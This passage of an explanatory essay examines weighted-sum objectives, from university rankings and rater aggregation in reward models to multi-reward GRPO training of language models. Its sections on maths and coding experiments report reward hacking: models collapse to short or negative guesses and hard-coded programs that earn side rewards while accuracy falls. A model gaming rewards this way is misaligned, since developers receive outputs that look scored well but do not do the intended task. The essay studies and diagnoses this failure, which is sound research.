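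The comparison with people also fails when the reward is removed. Taking away a lecturer's bonus can show whether she sought good reviews for the money or had come to believe in them. A policy normally receives no reward after training but keeps the behavior that the reward produced, so the same test can't show what the policy values. Unlike a law school dean, a model can also be restored from an earlier copy and trained again with different weights.

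A weighted reward may replace a judgment that belongs to the people the system affects. Hayes and colleagues describe a reservoir whose operators want to generate power, supply farmers with water and avoid floods. An engineer who sets penalties for water shortages and floods is deciding how many failed crops are as bad as a flooded house. Hayes and colleagues object that this puts the decision "where it does not belong: with the engineers", when it should be the government's. Vamplew and colleagues add that engineers are usually not experts in law or ethics and may not be responsible for how others use the system.

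This differs from value capture because the farmers may know exactly how much they value water and still value it as much as before, but the dam's gates open according to somebody else's trade-off.

### How one reward model merges its raters

Developers often train chatbots by having raters compare pairs of responses and choose the one they prefer. A second program, the reward model, learns from these choices to give each response a single score, even when raters disagree. The developers then train the chatbot to produce responses with high scores.

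Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose these users are 80 per cent of the total, and that essay tips are worth 3 to everyone, while information about the grant is worth 1 to high-income students and 20 to low-income students. The average value of the information is

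$$0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 20 = 4.8,$$

which is more than the 3 for essay tips. But essay tips win 80 per cent of the comparisons, so they get the higher reward. A low-income student's choice counts as one vote, however much depends on it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and every pair compared equally often, the standard method of training a reward model ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by the average share of raters who prefer it to each alternative. With more than two responses, this ranking can differ from the majority's preference.

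For example, suppose a chatbot can give a student blunt, gentle or flattering feedback on an essay. Sixty per cent of raters like blunt feedback best, then gentle, then flattering. The other 40 per cent like gentle feedback best, then flattering, then blunt. Blunt feedback gets 60 per cent of the votes against each alternative, so its average vote share is 60 per cent. Gentle feedback gets 40 per cent against blunt and 100 per cent against flattering, so its average is 70 per cent and the reward model ranks it first. If the developers had left out the flattering responses, blunt feedback would have come first.

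Raters can exploit this. If the 60 per cent who like blunt feedback falsely say they prefer flattering feedback to gentle feedback, the average for gentle feedback drops to 40 and blunt feedback wins. To game the score this way, they would need to know a good deal about how the others will vote.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained reward models on a dataset in which raters had judged half the comparisons for helpfulness and honesty and the other half for harmlessness. They then took prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer and counted how often each model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. The model trained only on the helpfulness half did so on 52.4 per cent of the prompts, the model trained only on the harmlessness half on 3.7 per cent, and the model trained on both on 25.1 per cent. The model trained only on the harmlessness half was no better than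 chance at picking the more helpful answer to ordinary questions.

They then trained models to estimate a range of scores for each response instead of one. A wide range can indicate that raters disagree or are using different standards. When the researchers judged each response by the bottom of its range, the better of their two versions scored the harmful answer higher on only 13.4 per cent of the prompts. On ordinary questions, it scored the more helpful answer higher 66.2 per cent of the time, compared with 68.2 per cent for the standard model trained on both halves. The researchers compared the reward models but didn't train chatbots with them.

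### The case for a shared standard

Some decisions can't follow each person's own trade-offs. A reservoir has only one water level at a time, even when farmers and shoreline residents want different ones. Somebody has to choose one policy for all of them, and publishing the weights at least gives them something to contest.

The economist John Harsanyi gave a more formal argument for a weighted sum in 1955. He assumed that each person's preferences and the group's preferences fit the theory of rational choice, and that the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever every member is. He proved that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Skalse and Abate note that their theorem about rewards is closely related. But Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights, so the farmers and the shore residents could accept it and still disagree about how much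 each should count.

Merging raters' choices can also remove errors. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if the choices differ only because of random mistakes that affect every response in the same way, the reward model will usually rank responses by their average value. The Pell Grant example goes wrong because users really do differ in how they value the responses, and they differ much more on one response than on the other.

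No method can always recover average value from comparisons alone, because a rater's choice doesn't reveal how strongly the rater feels. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that even if developers could measure this, catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Giving every vote equal weight limits how much a few fanatics can affect a chatbot, but it also limits the influence of the students who need the grant.

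The case for a shared standard is therefore stronger for some of a chatbot's behaviour than for the rest. If it helps one user make a weapon, other people could be hurt, so they have a claim to a common rule. But advice on paying for college mainly affects the student who asks. The chatbot could ask about each student's income and tailor its advice, and no one else would have to accept the same trade-off.

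## How weighted rewards fail in training language models

Even when designers have every right to set the trade-offs and choose their weights carefully, training may not produce the trade-offs they intended. In several experiments from 2026, language models earned one reward for correct answers and others for qualities such as brevity or tidy formatting. Many of the models stopped working through the problems and guessed quickly instead, a trade that few designers would have accepted.

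### One step of GRPO

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a popular method for training language models on rewards. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and a program gives each one a reward. GRPO then works out how each answer did compared with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

Here $r_i$ is the answer's reward, $\bar{r}$ is the group's mean reward and $s$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, $A_i$, is the answer's advantage. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. *COPO* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains that comparing answers within a group removes the need for the extra network that other methods use to estimate how well an answer should do.

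Suppose the program gives an answer 1 point for being correct and 1 point for being under 200 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). The designers care much more about correctness, so they weight it 0.9 and brevity 0.1. The model writes four answers to a hard problem. All four are wrong, and one of them is short. The rewards are 0.1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.025 and a standard deviation of 0.0433, so the short answer's advantage is

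$$\frac{0.1 - 0.025}{0.0433} = 1.73.$$

If the designers had weighted brevity at 0.5, the short answer would have scored five times as far above the mean, but the standard deviation would also have been five times as large, so the advantage would still have been 1.73. Any brevity weight above zero gives the same result.

The weights start to matter when one of the answers is correct. The table adds a second group, in which one answer is correct but long, one is wrong but short, and two are wrong and long.

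| Group | Answer | Advantage, weights 0.9 and 0.1 | Advantage, weights 0.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All wrong | Wrong, short | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| All wrong | Wrong, long (three answers) | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| One correct | Correct, long | 1.72 | 1.00 |
| One correct | Wrong, short | −0.40 | 1.00 |
| One correct | Wrong, long (two answers) | −0.66 | −1.00 |

In the second group, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 discourage the short wrong answer, as the designers intended, but equal weights encourage it as strongly as they encourage the correct one.

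Groups without a correct answer are common when problems are hard. If a model solves a problem 5 per cent of the time, 81 per cent of its groups of four answers will contain no correct one. If correctness is the only reward, every answer in such a group scores 0, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the group. Han and colleagues regard this as a waste of training data, especially for small models, which get most of their groups entirely wrong. If the designers add a reward for brevity, however small its weight, the model learns to be brief from any of these groups that contains both short and long answers.

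Lowering the weight on brevity makes no difference in a group where every answer is wrong. The lecturer who split her time between research and teaching, by contrast, always gained less from an hour of class preparation when the department lowered the weight on teaching.

### Five steps of a maths run

Yuan and colleagues saw a model's accuracy collapse while training it on maths problems. They gave up to one point each for accuracy, correct format and staying within a length limit, for a maximum of 3. Between steps 35 and 40 of training, the average total rose from 1.445 to 1.973, while average accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The other two rewards together rose from 1.187 to 1.883 out of a possible 2, because the model had started to write short, correctly formatted answers that were wrong.

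They explain the failure in two stages. The first, "profile aliasing", is the loss of information when separate scores are added into one total. The second, "shortcut lock-in", develops during training. Format and length are easier to learn than maths, so they improve first and account for most of the early gains. Soon most answers in a group are short and well formatted but wrong. Few correct answers are left for training to reinforce, and when all the answers in a group earn the same 2 points, the model learns nothing from that group. It is then unlikely to recover.

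The second stage seems to explain more than the first. The total does favour a tidy correct answer, worth 3 points, over a tidy wrong one, worth 2, but the model can produce a tidy wrong answer almost every time. On hard problems, long reasoning often reaches the length limit before the model has closed its answer properly, so it loses the format and length rewards as well. Suppose a model that reasons at length finishes in time on 60 per cent of its attempts, half of its finished answers are correct, and unfinished answers earn nothing. It will average 0.6 × 2.5 = 1.5 points, while a tidy guess that is always wrong earns 2.

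The guess would still earn more than the careful model if accuracy had twice the weight of each of the other rewards. With weights of 1.5, 0.75 and 0.75, the careful model averages 1.35 points and the guess earns 1.5. Yuan and colleagues tried these weights. The table shows average scores out of 100 on three sets of test problems for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) from the Chinese company Alibaba.

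| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 |
| GRPO, equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 |
| GRPO, accuracy weighted double | 45.9 | 97.2 | 97.1 |
| PPO, equal weights | 54.3 | 53.5 | 55.8 |

With equal weights, the average of the three scores rose from 46.0 to 75.4, although the model had become much worse at maths. Doubling the relative weight on accuracy recovered less than half of the loss. Accuracy fell most on the hardest problems, from 26.0 to 6.8 on AIME, a demanding American school competition, compared with a fall from 86.4 to 72.0 on the easiest of the three sets. On harder problems, a guess is less likely to be right and a full solution is more likely to exceed the length limit.

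The last row of the table shows results for Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older method that compares each answer's reward with a second network's estimate instead of with the rewards of a group. Accuracy hardly fell, which might mean that comparing answers within groups causes much of the damage. But PPO also raised the format score far less and did not change the length score, so it may have avoided the shortcut partly by learning less from the easy rewards.

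The shortcut didn't always lower accuracy. Under the same equal weights and GRPO, a weaker model, DeepSeek-Math-7B, raised its average accuracy from 8.5 to 15.9. It had much more to learn, and 80 per cent of its answers were in the wrong format at the start.

Results on other tasks were mixed. Yuan and colleagues trained two models to answer questions with citations, rewarding correctness and citation quality equally. On one set of questions, both models improved on both measures. On another, the citation score of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B rose from 38.9 to 71.7 while its correctness fell from 21.7 to 14.8. A third experiment rewarded helpfulness, correctness and coherence, which are usually correlated, and all three rose. This last result is weaker than it looks because the reward model used in training also scored the final test, so any flaw in it that the language models had learned to exploit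 would have raised their scores.

### A guess against a solution

Li and colleagues used a simple mathematical model to work out when a language model learns to pursue a side reward at the expense of the main one. In their setup, the language model responds to one prompt by writing a full solution, writing a short guess, or doing something that earns nothing. It can earn 1 point for correctness and 1 for brevity.

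The guess always earns the brevity point, and it is correct with probability $\eta$. The solution earns both points with the same probability $\eta$. Otherwise it is too long for the brevity point and is correct with probability $\rho$. If $\eta$ is 0.1 and $\rho$ is 0.9, the solution is correct 91 per cent of the time and the guess only 10 per cent. Yet with one point for each success, the solution averages 0.91 + 0.10 = 1.01 points and the guess averages 0.10 + 1 = 1.10. In general, the guess is ahead by

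$$(1-\eta)(1-\rho),$$

which is above zero unless one of the two probabilities is exactly 1. A small chance of failing at the main task is enough to put the guess ahead, because the guess never fails to be short.

Li and colleagues prove that GRPO will then drive the probability of guessing towards 1. This holds for any rule that gives the same total when the two rewards are swapped, as long as one success earns more than none and a second success doesn't lower the total. It also holds even if the model almost always writes full solutions at the start. In one calculation, the model began by writing solutions 45 per cent of the time and guesses 5 per cent of the time. Solutions became more common at first, but then guesses replaced them. After about 10,000 updates, 99 per cent of its answers were guesses.

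The theorem describes the long run, which may take many updates to arrive. With $\rho$ at 0.5 and $\eta$ at 0.8, one calculation took a million updates to reach 99 per cent. The theorem also describes average updates, ignoring chance variation in which answers the model writes. Its least realistic assumption is probably that the chance of solving the problem never changes. A real model can get better at maths during training, and the advantage of guessing shrinks as $\rho$ approaches 1. Whether guessing takes over in practice may depend on whether the model learns to solve problems faster than it learns to skip them.

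The theorem also does not show that guessing is a mistake. Designers who value brevity as much as correctness should prefer 1.10 points to 1.01. The lecturer's department likewise got what it asked for when she spent all her time on teaching. Guessing is a failure if the designers care mainly about correctness and chose equal weights for convenience. If their true weights are 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for brevity, they should prefer the solution whenever $\rho$ is above one ninth.

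### How low a side reward's weight has to be

The obvious response is to put those true weights into the reward. The theorem doesn't cover unequal weights, so Li and colleagues calculated the outcome numerically in the same model, for the case where no answer can earn both points. The table shows how large the side reward's weight can be, as a proportion of the main reward's, before the model stops choosing solutions.

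| Chance that a solution is correct | Without dividing by the standard deviation | GRPO, starting with 85% solutions | GRPO, starting with 60% guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0 |

The second column follows from average rewards. A solution that is correct half the time earns half the main weight on average, so it earns more than a guaranteed side reward with less than half that weight. A designer might have this sort of trade-off in mind.

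In GRPO, dividing by the standard deviation raises the limit on the side reward for easy problems and lowers it for hard ones. If three of four answers to an easy problem are correct and the fourth is a short guess, the guess gets an advantage of −1.73 however close its reward is to theirs. On hard problems, most groups contain no correct answer, so the side reward's weight cancels, as in the first example. The zero in the last row means that guessing took over even when the side reward had a thousandth of the main reward's weight.

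A training set normally mixes easy and hard problems, so Li and colleagues argue that no single weight is safe for all of it. But their calculation assumes the model learns each problem separately. In practice, what a model learns from easy problems can help it with hard ones, and a habit of guessing can spread from hard problems to easy ones.

### Nine-token answers

Li and colleagues then trained real language models, mostly for 500 steps each. In the maths experiments, the main reward was for a correct final answer. One series added a side reward for answers under 200 tokens, which a developer might well do to save time and money. Another added a side reward for any final answer below zero, which no developer would want but which imitates a fault in a marking program. The correct answer was negative in only about 5 per cent of the problems. The table shows the share of test problems that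 each model solved at least once in four attempts.

| Reward | Brevity, 1.7 billion parameters | Brevity, 4 billion | Negative answers, 1.7 billion | Negative answers, 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.140 | 0.076 | 0.140 | 0.076 |
| Correctness only | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.481 | 0.634 |
| Equal weights | 0.138 | 0.220 | 0.026 | 0.041 |
| 0.9 for correctness, 0.1 for the side reward | 0.202 | 0.213 | 0.040 | 0.616 |

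For the larger model, adding an equal reward for brevity cut the share of problems solved from 63.4% to 22.0%. Its answers averaged nine tokens, just enough for the required template and a number. The smaller model was given a problem that required finding the remainder when 46 to the power of 925 is divided by 21. When trained on correctness alone, it worked through the problem in 205 tokens and got the correct answer, 4. With the brevity reward added, it wrote "Answer:" and a boxed 1.

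The 0.9 and 0.1 weights failed in three of the four cases. They worked only for the larger model in the negative-answer test, where it solved almost as many problems as when it was rewarded for correctness alone. With the same weights, the smaller model gave a negative answer 99.9 per cent of the time. Li and colleagues also tried side weights from 0.1 to 0.5 on the smaller model and found that lower weights only delayed the collapse. It isn't clear why the larger model didn't collapse. It had solved fewer problems than the smaller one before training, so a better start cannot be the reason. Perhaps it learned quickly enough that groups without a correct answer became rare.

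Training stopped every answer at 512 tokens, which helps explain the low untrained scores. The untrained 4-billion-parameter model averaged 497 tokens, so many of its answers must have been cut off. A related model with 30 billion parameters got only 5 per cent of problems right with a 512-token limit, and 68 per cent with a limit of 8,192. The tight limit made correct answers rare at the start of training, and when they are rare, a side reward's weight has no effect under GRPO. A developer who allowed longer answers might see less damage.

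The collapse also occurred in models that started out strong. Before any training, two Llama models could solve 81 and 87 per cent of an easier set of problems within four attempts. After training with equal rewards for correct answers and negative ones, they solved about 8 per cent.

The same thing happened when models were trained to write computer programs. Li and colleagues gave one reward for passing all the tests and an equal one for running in under 60 milliseconds. Trained on the test reward alone, the 4-billion-parameter model solved 59 per cent of problems in four attempts. Adding the speed reward cut this to 35 per cent, below the 46 per cent it had solved before training. Its programs now ran in 63 milliseconds on average instead of 486, but many of them were wrong. One program from the smaller model printed a fixed answer without reading its input.

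Speed and brevity are reasonable goals, and a program can measure both almost perfectly. A nine-token answer really is short, whereas the teacher's grades in Kleinberg and Raghavan's example went wrong because a student could raise them by cheating. Adding the two rewards together caused the harm here, because the model could earn the easy one without attempting the hard one.

Developers often penalise a model for moving away from its original behaviour, to keep it from learning bad habits. Li and colleagues' main runs had no such penalty, so they tried adding one to the equal-weight brevity reward. A light penalty left the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a single attempt at 0.203, no better than without it. A penalty a hundred times heavier prevented the short guesses, but accuracy ended at 0.054, barely above the untrained model's 0.049.

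### When training misses its own target

The word "hacking" suggests that the model found a way to get a higher score. We can check this by using figures from Li and colleagues to score each finished 4-billion-parameter model under both sets of weights. The first two columns give the shares of single attempts that were correct and that were short.

| Trained on | Correct | Short | Score with equal weights | Score with 0.9 and 0.1 |
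|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.503 | 0.199 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| Equal weights | 0.207 | 1.000 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.200 | 1.000 | 0.60 | 0.28 |

With equal weights, the model that guesses scores higher, 0.60 against 0.35. Training raised the score the designers had chosen, so the weights are at fault.

With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the model that guesses scores 0.28, while the model trained on correctness alone scores 0.47, even though brevity played no part in its training. The formula correctly ranks the model that solves problems above the one that guesses, yet training with it still produced the one that guesses. A designer who checked whether the formula's trade-offs were sensible, as Ravallion did with the Human Development Index, would have found nothing wrong with it.

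The cancelling weight is a plausible explanation, but these results don't prove it. Once a model writes only short guesses, almost any method would have trouble getting it to write full solutions again, because there are none left to reward. A clearer test would be to train with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 without dividing by the standard deviation. Li and colleagues left out the division only in runs with equal weights, and those collapsed too, as their theorem predicts.

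### A search agent with five rewards

Verma (2026) describes a similar failure in a more complicated system. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* is an engineer's account of training models on one or a few graphics processors. One project trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching a collection of documents.

When rewarded only for correctness, the model often answered from memory and made little use of the search tool. Verma therefore added a reward for using words from the retrieved passages, and penalties for making too many searches, repeating searches and writing invalid commands, all combined in a weighted sum that gave correctness a weight of 1. At first the model improved. By step 1,000 its training score was about 0.50 and 88 per cent of its answers counted as grounded in the passages. But the share of new questions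 it answered exactly right had fallen from about 26.8 per cent at step 500 to 19.9 per cent.

Around step 1,300, the model's answers became extremely long and training broke down. Verma thought the length limit was to blame and doubled it, but training broke down again about a hundred steps later. He concluded that the problem was the form of the reward, which favored good search habits whether or not the answer was right. He thought different weights would only have led the model to a different shortcut.

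The evidence for this is weaker than the story makes it seem. Training on correctness alone also went wrong. The model made more and more pointless searches, and Verma stopped the run at about step 600. When he later compared several versions of the reward, the plain sum lasted longer than correctness alone but performed worse than the version he eventually adopted. His explanation is that several rewards are less likely to all stop providing a signal at once. The extra rewards may therefore have kept the model learning for a while but also drawn it away from correct answers.

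The accuracy figures are also uncertain. Verma reports that two tests of a later model, each using 500 questions from every dataset, gave average accuracies of 30.8 and 23.1 per cent, and that he has not reconciled them. That gap is larger than the drop from 26.8 to 19.9, so the drop is convincing only if 26.8 and 19.9 came from the same test under the same conditions.

### Larger models and ordinary rewards

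Most of the models in these experiments had between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. Li and colleagues' largest model had 30 billion, and its results were more complicated. With an equal reward for brevity, it fell to nine-token answers early in training, recovered, and then alternated between guesses and solutions. Its final accuracy was 0.579, compared with 0.708 when only correctness was rewarded. With the reward for negative answers, its accuracy matched that of the correctness-only model for most of the run and then dropped to 0.044, so a developer who stopped training before the drop would have seen no sign of trouble.

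Accuracy scores can also hide the fact that a model has stopped showing its reasoning. On very hard problems, a small Llama model trained on correctness alone reached an accuracy of only 0.201. The version with the brevity reward still reached 0.172, although its answers were only about eight tokens long and showed no reasoning.

Li and colleagues describe all their side rewards as synthetic, and they included the one for negative answers to cause problems. The brevity reward is more realistic, but it switches from 0 to 1 at a fixed length and gives the same reward to a nine-token guess as to a concise proof. Their paper and the one by Yuan and colleagues are recent preprints, so other groups have had little time to repeat the experiments.

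Adding rewards together doesn't always end this way. Yuan and colleagues based their accuracy and format rewards on those of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. Li and colleagues list DeepSeek-R1's developers among those who use weighted sums to combine rewards. DeepSeek-R1 did not lose its ability to reason, and Han and colleagues credit it with showing how much reinforcement learning can improve reasoning.

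Under the two-reward model, a format reward might usually be harmless because a language model can normally put a correct answer in the right format as easily as a wrong one. If it can solve the problem, $\eta$, the chance of earning both rewards together, is therefore high. Guessing then has little advantage and would take over slowly, if at all. In Yuan and colleagues' maths training run, however, a long solution could hit the length limit before the language model had finished formatting it. Format and accuracy then conflicted on the hardest problems, so the safety of a format reward can depend on the length limit.

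## Ways of combining objectives that leave less to game

Developers combining rewards and ministries ranking universities can use a rule other than addition to combine the measurements, publish them separately, or let somebody else choose the weights. Each option prevents some kinds of gaming and has its own drawbacks. Only a few let the people who use the score, or are affected by it, weigh the goals for themselves.

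### Three universities with the same score

The ministry weights research at 0.5, teaching at 0.3 and access at 0.2. University A scores 80, 40 and 50 on these, B scores 50, 80 and 65, and C scores 100, 40 and 0. These very different universities all get a weighted score of 62, but other rules for combining the scores separate them.

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 62 | 62 | 62 |
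| Weighted geometric mean | 59 | 61 | 0 |
| Weighted sum, with a minimum of 20 on each dimension | 62 | 62 | fails |
| Weights chosen by each university, between 0.2 and 0.5 | 63 | 69.5 | 62 |

The geometric mean of two scores is the square root of their product, so 90 and 10 give 30, while an ordinary average gives 50. With weights, each score is raised to the power of its weight before the multiplication:

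$$S = x_1^{0.5} \times x_2^{0.3} \times x_3^{0.2}.$$

C's zero on access therefore makes its whole score zero, and B moves slightly ahead of A because its results are more even.

This rule also changes how people divide their effort. The lecturer with ten spare hours and weights of 0.6 for research and 0.4 for teaching spent all ten hours on teaching under a weighted sum, because she earns points there twice as fast. If the department scores only what she does in those hours and uses a geometric mean with the same weights, ten hours of teaching give her a combined score of 0, because her research score is 0. Her best plan is six hours of research and four of teaching. The weights now set the shares of her time, however fast she earns points on either task, so a small change in the weights no longer moves all her hours from one task to the other.

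The drawback of a geometric mean is that the rate at which it trades one objective for another varies enormously, which is why a year of life in Zimbabwe came out as worth 51 cents. A university with scores of 90 and 1 can raise its geometric mean from 9.5 to 13.4 by turning the 1 into a 2, so it has a strong reason to improve that number, honestly or not. The rule also doesn't fix bad measurements, so the lecturer would still be tempted to spend her four teaching hours courting good reviews.

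A minimum threshold excludes C without affecting how A and B compare. But it makes the last point needed to reach the threshold extremely valuable, as it did for ambulance trusts. A sliding penalty would reduce this effect. If the government had charged half a penalty point for each percentage point below 75, a trust that went from 64 to 65 per cent would have cut its penalty by half a point instead of four, and by another half point for each further percentage point up to 75. The announcement would be less dramatic, though, and fear of a dramatic announcement seems to have been part of what made NHS managers act.

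### Letting someone else do the weighing

With geometric means and thresholds, designers still decide the trade-offs. An agency that publishes only separate scores, as the World Bank now does with *Business Ready*, leaves the trade-offs to its readers. Without a total, a university can't offset its neglect of poor students with strong research. But people make trade-offs inconsistently, as the bank that let supervisors weight its scorecard found. A newspaper can also average the published scores and print its own ranking.

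An agency can instead publish the data and let each reader set the weights. A student who cares mostly about teaching might choose 0.2 for research, 0.6 for teaching and 0.2 for access, which gives B 71, A 50 and C 44. A student who wants to be a scientist might choose 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, which puts C first with 78. Both have to decide what they want, a step that applicants skip when they simply follow a ranking. A university also has less to gain from tailoring itself to one formula when its applicants use hundreds. But if the website starts with suggested weights, many readers will probably keep them, and those weights will then matter almost as much as a magazine's.

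None of this helps the lecturer, whose dean may still judge her by somebody else's numbers. Letting the rated body choose its own weights would matter more to her. In the last row of the table, each university puts 0.5 on its best dimension, 0.3 on the next and 0.2 on its worst. Without limits on the weights, each would put all the weight on its best dimension, so A and B would tie at 80 and C would get 100.

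The timing of a university's choice matters as much as its freedom to choose. A university that has to commit itself several years ahead must decide what it wants to be good at, whereas one that chooses after the results are in can do so by arithmetic, without judging what a university is for. The experiments on surrogation give some reason to expect a benefit, since managers who had selected the strategy, or who could modify their measures, were less likely to confuse the measure with the goal. However, the universities' totals would no longer be comparable, and a cautious university would still choose goals it finds easy.

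### Weights kept secret

People can't aim at weights they don't know. In 1830, Jeremy Bentham recommended that civil service examiners keep the content of their tests secret so that candidates would have to study everything. Bevan and Hood made a similar suggestion for English hospitals in 2004, and in 2010 *U.S. News* signalled that it would stop being "totally transparent" about its methods. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) recounts these cases and analyses when secrecy works.

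One extension of Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of a worker with two competing tasks assumes that one task is easier for the worker, and that only the worker knows which. The employer wants a reasonable balance of both. If the employer publishes the weights, the worker puts too much effort into the easier task. Letting the worker choose from a menu of published schemes doesn't solve the problem. But a worker who dislikes risk and doesn't know which task will pay more is safest doing some of each.

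Suppose the lecturer's department announces equal weights for teaching and research. Teaching earns her 2 points an hour and research earns 1, so she spends all ten hours teaching and gets 0.5 × 20 = 10 points. Now suppose the dean will instead toss a coin at the end of the year and count either research alone or teaching alone. If she values her points at their square root, so that each extra point matters less than the one before, her best plan is to spend 3 hours 20 minutes on research and 6 hours 40 minutes on teaching.

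She is worse off with this balance. She will end up with either 3.3 points or 13.3, and she would happily swap that gamble for a certain 7.5. The department would have to compensate her to make the job as attractive as it was. If she didn't mind risk at all, she would teach for all ten hours, with or without the coin toss.

Ederer and colleagues conclude that secrecy can work better than openness even though it exposes the worker to risk, and that in some environments it removes the whole disadvantage of not knowing what the worker knows. But they compare only schemes in which pay is a weighted sum once the weights are revealed. A more cautious lecturer, who valued her points by their logarithm, would split her time evenly under the coin toss. She would do the same under a published geometric mean with equal weights, so in this example, at least, a different formula gives the benefit of secrecy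 without the risk.

Secrecy also causes problems outside the model. Weights leak, as Kleinberg and Raghavan warned, and insiders learn them first. Nobody could have worked out what the Human Development Index implied about longevity if its formula had been secret. Secrecy doesn't reliably return judgment to the lecturer either. She might fall back on her own idea of a good academic, but she might equally try to guess what the dean wants.

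### Other rules in training

Developers can change the rule that combines a language model's rewards during training. Li and colleagues tried several other rules in experiments where adding two rewards had taught models to guess. The table gives the share of test problems that each Qwen model solved at least once in four attempts.

| Rule | Brevity, 1.7 billion parameters | Brevity, 4 billion | Negative answers, 1.7 billion | Negative answers, 4 billion |
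|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.481 | 0.634 |
| Equal sum | 0.138 | 0.220 | 0.026 | 0.041 |
| Each reward normalised separately (MO-GRPO) | 0.151 | 0.217 | 0.033 | 0.021 |
| Constraint on the side reward | 0.140 | 0.222 | 0.035 | 0.040 |
| Credit only when both rewards are earned | 0.142 | 0.219 | 0.387 | 0.051 |
| Gating on correctness | 0.453 | 0.581 | 0.494 | 0.632 |

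Only gating did well in all four tests. The other rules address real problems, however, and some of them worked better elsewhere.

### Normalising each reward separately

GRPO divides by the spread of the total reward, so a reward that varies a lot within a group affects the advantage much more than one that varies little. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proved this for very large groups. With two uncorrelated rewards whose standard deviations are 1 and 5, the correlation with the advantage is 0.20 for the first and 0.98 for the second. Their effective weights differ even though their stated weights are equal, as with the dean's scores for publications and teaching.

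Their solution, Multi-Objective GRPO (MO-GRPO), puts each reward on its own scale before adding:

$$A_i = \sum_k \frac{r_{ik} - \bar r_k}{s_k},$$

where $r_{ik}$ is answer $i$'s score on reward $k$, and $\bar r_k$ and $s_k$ are the group's mean and standard deviation for that reward. In the example, both correlations become 0.71.

The researchers trained models to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. Under GRPO, a small Llama model ended up answering in English, which the readability program scored as very easy Japanese. Its average readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90, while its accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. With MO-GRPO, readability was 0.69 and accuracy 0.66. In comparisons judged by another language model, the MO-GRPO translations were rated better than the untrained model's 68.8 per cent of the time, and the GRPO translations 35.6 per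 cent.

Translation into Chinese went wrong in the same way, and here the researchers also tried repairing the measure by adding a heavy penalty for text that wasn't Chinese. The share of such text fell from 68.7 to 1.2 per cent under GRPO and from 5.6 to 0.6 per cent under MO-GRPO. The two methods' ratings from the judge were now almost equal, at 71.5 and 74.0 per cent. Much of the apparent fault in the sum therefore came from the readability program.

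When Ichihara and colleagues used MO-GRPO to train a model on two conflicting rewards, the model barely changed. They consider this the right result if both goals matter. They also warn that treating goals equally is a problem when one should come first, as safety should come before style.

In *GDPO* (Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization), Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) normalise each reward in the same way, then rescale the advantages across the whole batch of prompts so that they don't grow with the number of rewards. They were concerned that GRPO discards information. Suppose a model writes two answers, and one earns no rewards. GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 whether the other answer earns one reward or two. Under GDPO, earning two rewards instead of one doubles the advantages to −1.41 and 1.41 before the final rescaling.

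Developers can also apply weights after the normalisation:

$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{ik} - \bar r_k}{s_k}.$$

This should prevent the weights from cancelling out, as they can in ordinary GRPO, so that a low weight stays low even on problems the model can't solve. Suppose all four answers to a hard problem are wrong and only one is short. Correctness doesn't vary, so it contributes nothing. With a brevity weight of 0.1, the short answer gets an advantage of 0.1 × 1.73 = 0.17, whereas ordinary GRPO would give it 1.73.

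Liu and colleagues used GDPO and GRPO to train DeepSeek-R1-7B to solve maths problems in under 4,000 tokens. On the AIME competition, GDPO reached an accuracy of 53.1 per cent, compared with 50.2 for GRPO, and broke the length limit less often. The untrained model was more accurate, at 55.4 per cent, but broke the limit on 85.6 per cent of its answers. Lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.5 hardly changed how often the model stayed within the limit. Its answers became clearly longer only when the weight was 0.25. Perhaps brevity was so much easier to learn that half the weight was enough.

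Yuan and colleagues also tried GDPO, with equal weights, in the maths experiment where GRPO had cut average accuracy from 55.9 to 37.5. With GDPO, accuracy fell only to 52.5. Yet MO-GRPO, which is almost the same method, collapsed in all of Li and colleagues' tests with Qwen. Their calculations suggest that this happened because normalisation gives short answers a large advantage when they are rare. In their model of guesses and solutions, guessing took over in about 7,200 updates under MO-GRPO, faster than under GRPO. If more than about 18 per cent of answers could earn both rewards, the result depended on what the model did at the start.

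None of these papers tested a low weight after normalisation in the settings where Li and colleagues' models collapsed. That experiment would show whether the cancelling weights caused the collapse.

### Constraints and all-or-nothing credit

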